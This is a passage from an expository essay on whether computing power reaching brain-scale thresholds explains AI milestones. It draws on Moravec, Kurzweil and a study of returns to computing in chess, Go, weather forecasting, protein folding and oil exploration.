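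OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near Moravec's crossing, but the crossing can't have caused it. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a machine running at 10¹⁴ operations a second more than 6,000 years. OpenAI could train it because it had a large budget and many chips, not because one brain's worth of computing had fallen to $1,000. Carlsmith had warned that training a system takes far more computing than running it. One image classifier, for example, needed a billion times as many operations to train as to label a single picture.

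Supercomputers passed the same thresholds earlier, and nothing comparable happened. By 2004 several had exceeded 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's estimate from the 1980s. Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, had reached 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2020, well above Kurzweil's estimate. None of them behaved like a person, because nobody had software that could make them do so.

The level of computing power that Kurzweil associates with the singularity in 2045 is even less certain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument as an extrapolation of hardware trends combined with a guess at how much computing would disrupt society. It reports that his 2005 book predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, although the formula in the book's appendix gives a date around 2026.

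### What more computing achieved in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied how performance depends on computing in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient b is the gain from ten times as much computing. The table also shows how much of the variation in performance the line explains. Elo is the rating system for chess and Go players.

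| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Growth in computing per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | Error smaller by 0.30–0.36°F | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 145% (uncertain) |
| Oil drilling at BP | Success rate up 43 percentage points | 85% | 70% |

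Because performance depends on the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in computing power leads to linear improvement. In chess, computing power grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. At 242 points per order of magnitude, that implies a gain of 34 points a year, and programs actually gained about 38.

Weather forecasting shows how much computing this can take. The US weather agency's error in predicting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. According to the study's other estimates, halving that error takes roughly 300 million times as much computing. Doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions multiplies the computing required by eight, and forecasters would need about 2,000 times as much to reach their goal of a one-kilometre grid. But even small gains can be worth paying for, because forecasts are worth an estimated $31.5 billion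 a year to the US economy.

Computing did not necessarily cause all the improvement it "explained". Computing and algorithms improved together, so a regression on computing alone also attributes to it much of the effect of better algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include the effect of the algorithms needed to use more computing. They argue for causation from experiments in each field, such as weather agencies' tests of longer runs, and from the fact that the owners of these computers kept paying for more computing power.

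The evidence is also weaker in some fields than in others. The result for protein folding is based on five systems. For oil, the study had usable data from only one of four companies, BP, and calculated the 85 percent after removing a downward trend as easy wells ran out. That trend lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year, while extra computing raised it by about 10. Together these estimates imply that the success rate fell steadily, so the regression may not have separated the two effects well.

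Kurzweil concedes that a technology whose capability grows exponentially need not become exponentially more useful. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he says he thinks the Internet's value to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so exponential growth in users makes it more useful to each of them by the same amount every year. In his 2001 essay, he also called hardware as powerful as the brain "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability.

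### How steady progress beat the champions

Chess programs improved gradually for forty years, but the public remembers one week in May 1997. The Elo system explains how both can be true. A player's expected score, counting a draw as half a point, depends on the difference in rating:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

A program rated 200 points below the champion should score 24 percent, and one rated 200 points above should score 76 percent. At 38 points a year, that improvement takes more than ten years. But the result of a match switches from a loss to a win once the program scores more than half the points. In February 1996 Deep Blue scored two points out of six against Kasparov and lost. In May 1997 an improved version scored three and a half out of six and won, which was the first time Kasparov had lost a match.

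Thompson and colleagues report that IBM's Deep Blue team expected to gain about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed and used that estimate to decide how much hardware they needed. (The study mistakenly dates Deep Blue's victory to 1996.) Chess is therefore a rare case in which people named a threshold in advance, knew roughly how much computing it would take, and reached it.

Money helped determine the date. According to Moravec, chess brought computer companies millions of dollars' worth of free publicity, so they lent their best machines to it while most AI researchers made do with 1 MIPS. The cost of chess computers peaked around the two Kasparov matches and then fell, but the programs kept improving. By 2021 the best was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached.

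Go took almost twenty years longer. After one move by each player, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000, so looking ahead takes far more computing. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because it had about 75 times as many processors and its chips were 100 times better. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the increase came from better chips and half from using more.

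The cost of playing Go peaked twice because people decided to spend more, first in 2008, when the makers of the Go program MoGo ran its new search method on supercomputers, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo played Lee. Between the peaks, computing for Go got cheaper very quickly. The study reports that its cost fell 117 percent a year, but a cost can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the figure is probably the yearly growth in computing per dollar.

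Go is a weaker example of smooth progress than chess, because computing explains only half of the variation in performance and new methods mattered a great deal. But neither victory required a sudden increase in the price-performance of computing. The victories were sudden because people cared whether the computer or the human was better. Few people noticed when the program Chinook overtook the human champion at checkers in 1994, because fewer cared about checkers. Temperature forecasting has no human champion to beat, and its improvement since 1972 never produced a similar event.

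### Thresholds for single tasks

The same thing can happen when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Suppose a computer can do a job for $100 an hour, a person does it for $25, and the computer's cost halves every two years. For four years an employer has no reason to switch, and then the computer becomes the cheaper choice. In general,

years until the crossing = halving time × log₂(machine's cost ÷ wage)

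AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* makes a similar calculation for the whole brain. It compares brains and computers by how fast they move information internally, which may limit performance more than arithmetic does. Matching the brain by this measure cost an estimated $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts expected the cost to fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years, which implies a halving about every 1.3 years. If the cost halved every 2.5 years instead, reaching $100 an hour would take 14 to 27 years.

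Even when a machine becomes cheaper than human labor on a definite date, employers may take years to adopt it, because wages vary and some workplaces are harder to automate than others. The machine also has to do the job well enough, which may happen years before or after it becomes cheap enough.

The amount of computing a task needs is not fixed either. A study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 486 processor from 1994. That chip could execute at most about 100 million instructions a second, roughly a thirty-thousandth of Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, but a machine with the computing power Moravec estimated for the human brain could do the same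 work in about a second and a half. The brain's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to when a computer will master a particular task.

Cheap computing can also make an old method practical. Kurzweil argues that this happened to neural networks with many layers. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him in 1964 that adding layers should overcome the weaknesses of his simple network, but such networks needed more computing and data than anyone could afford. By Kurzweil's figures, price-performance improved 2.8-billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and the method began to succeed widely only in the 2010s. This is probably the best case for a level of computing that mattered across many tasks, though nobody predicted the level beforehand, and researchers also had better algorithms and much more data by then. A smaller change of the same kind occurred in oil exploration, where modelling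 the ground in three dimensions took too much computing until about 1982. Once practical, it roughly doubled the chance of drilling a successful well, from 30–35 percent to 70 percent.

Moravec compared the advance of computers to a slow flood over a landscape of human abilities. Arithmetic and record-keeping lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water covers each ability at a different time, so someone whose work lies at the waterline can lose it quickly while most people notice nothing. He expected the water to cover the peaks by about the middle of this century.

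If tasks cross their thresholds at very different times, the economy as a whole can change gradually even though each task changes abruptly. An abrupt change across the whole economy is more likely if one system can learn many kinds of work than if each task needs its own machine, such as Deep Blue for chess.
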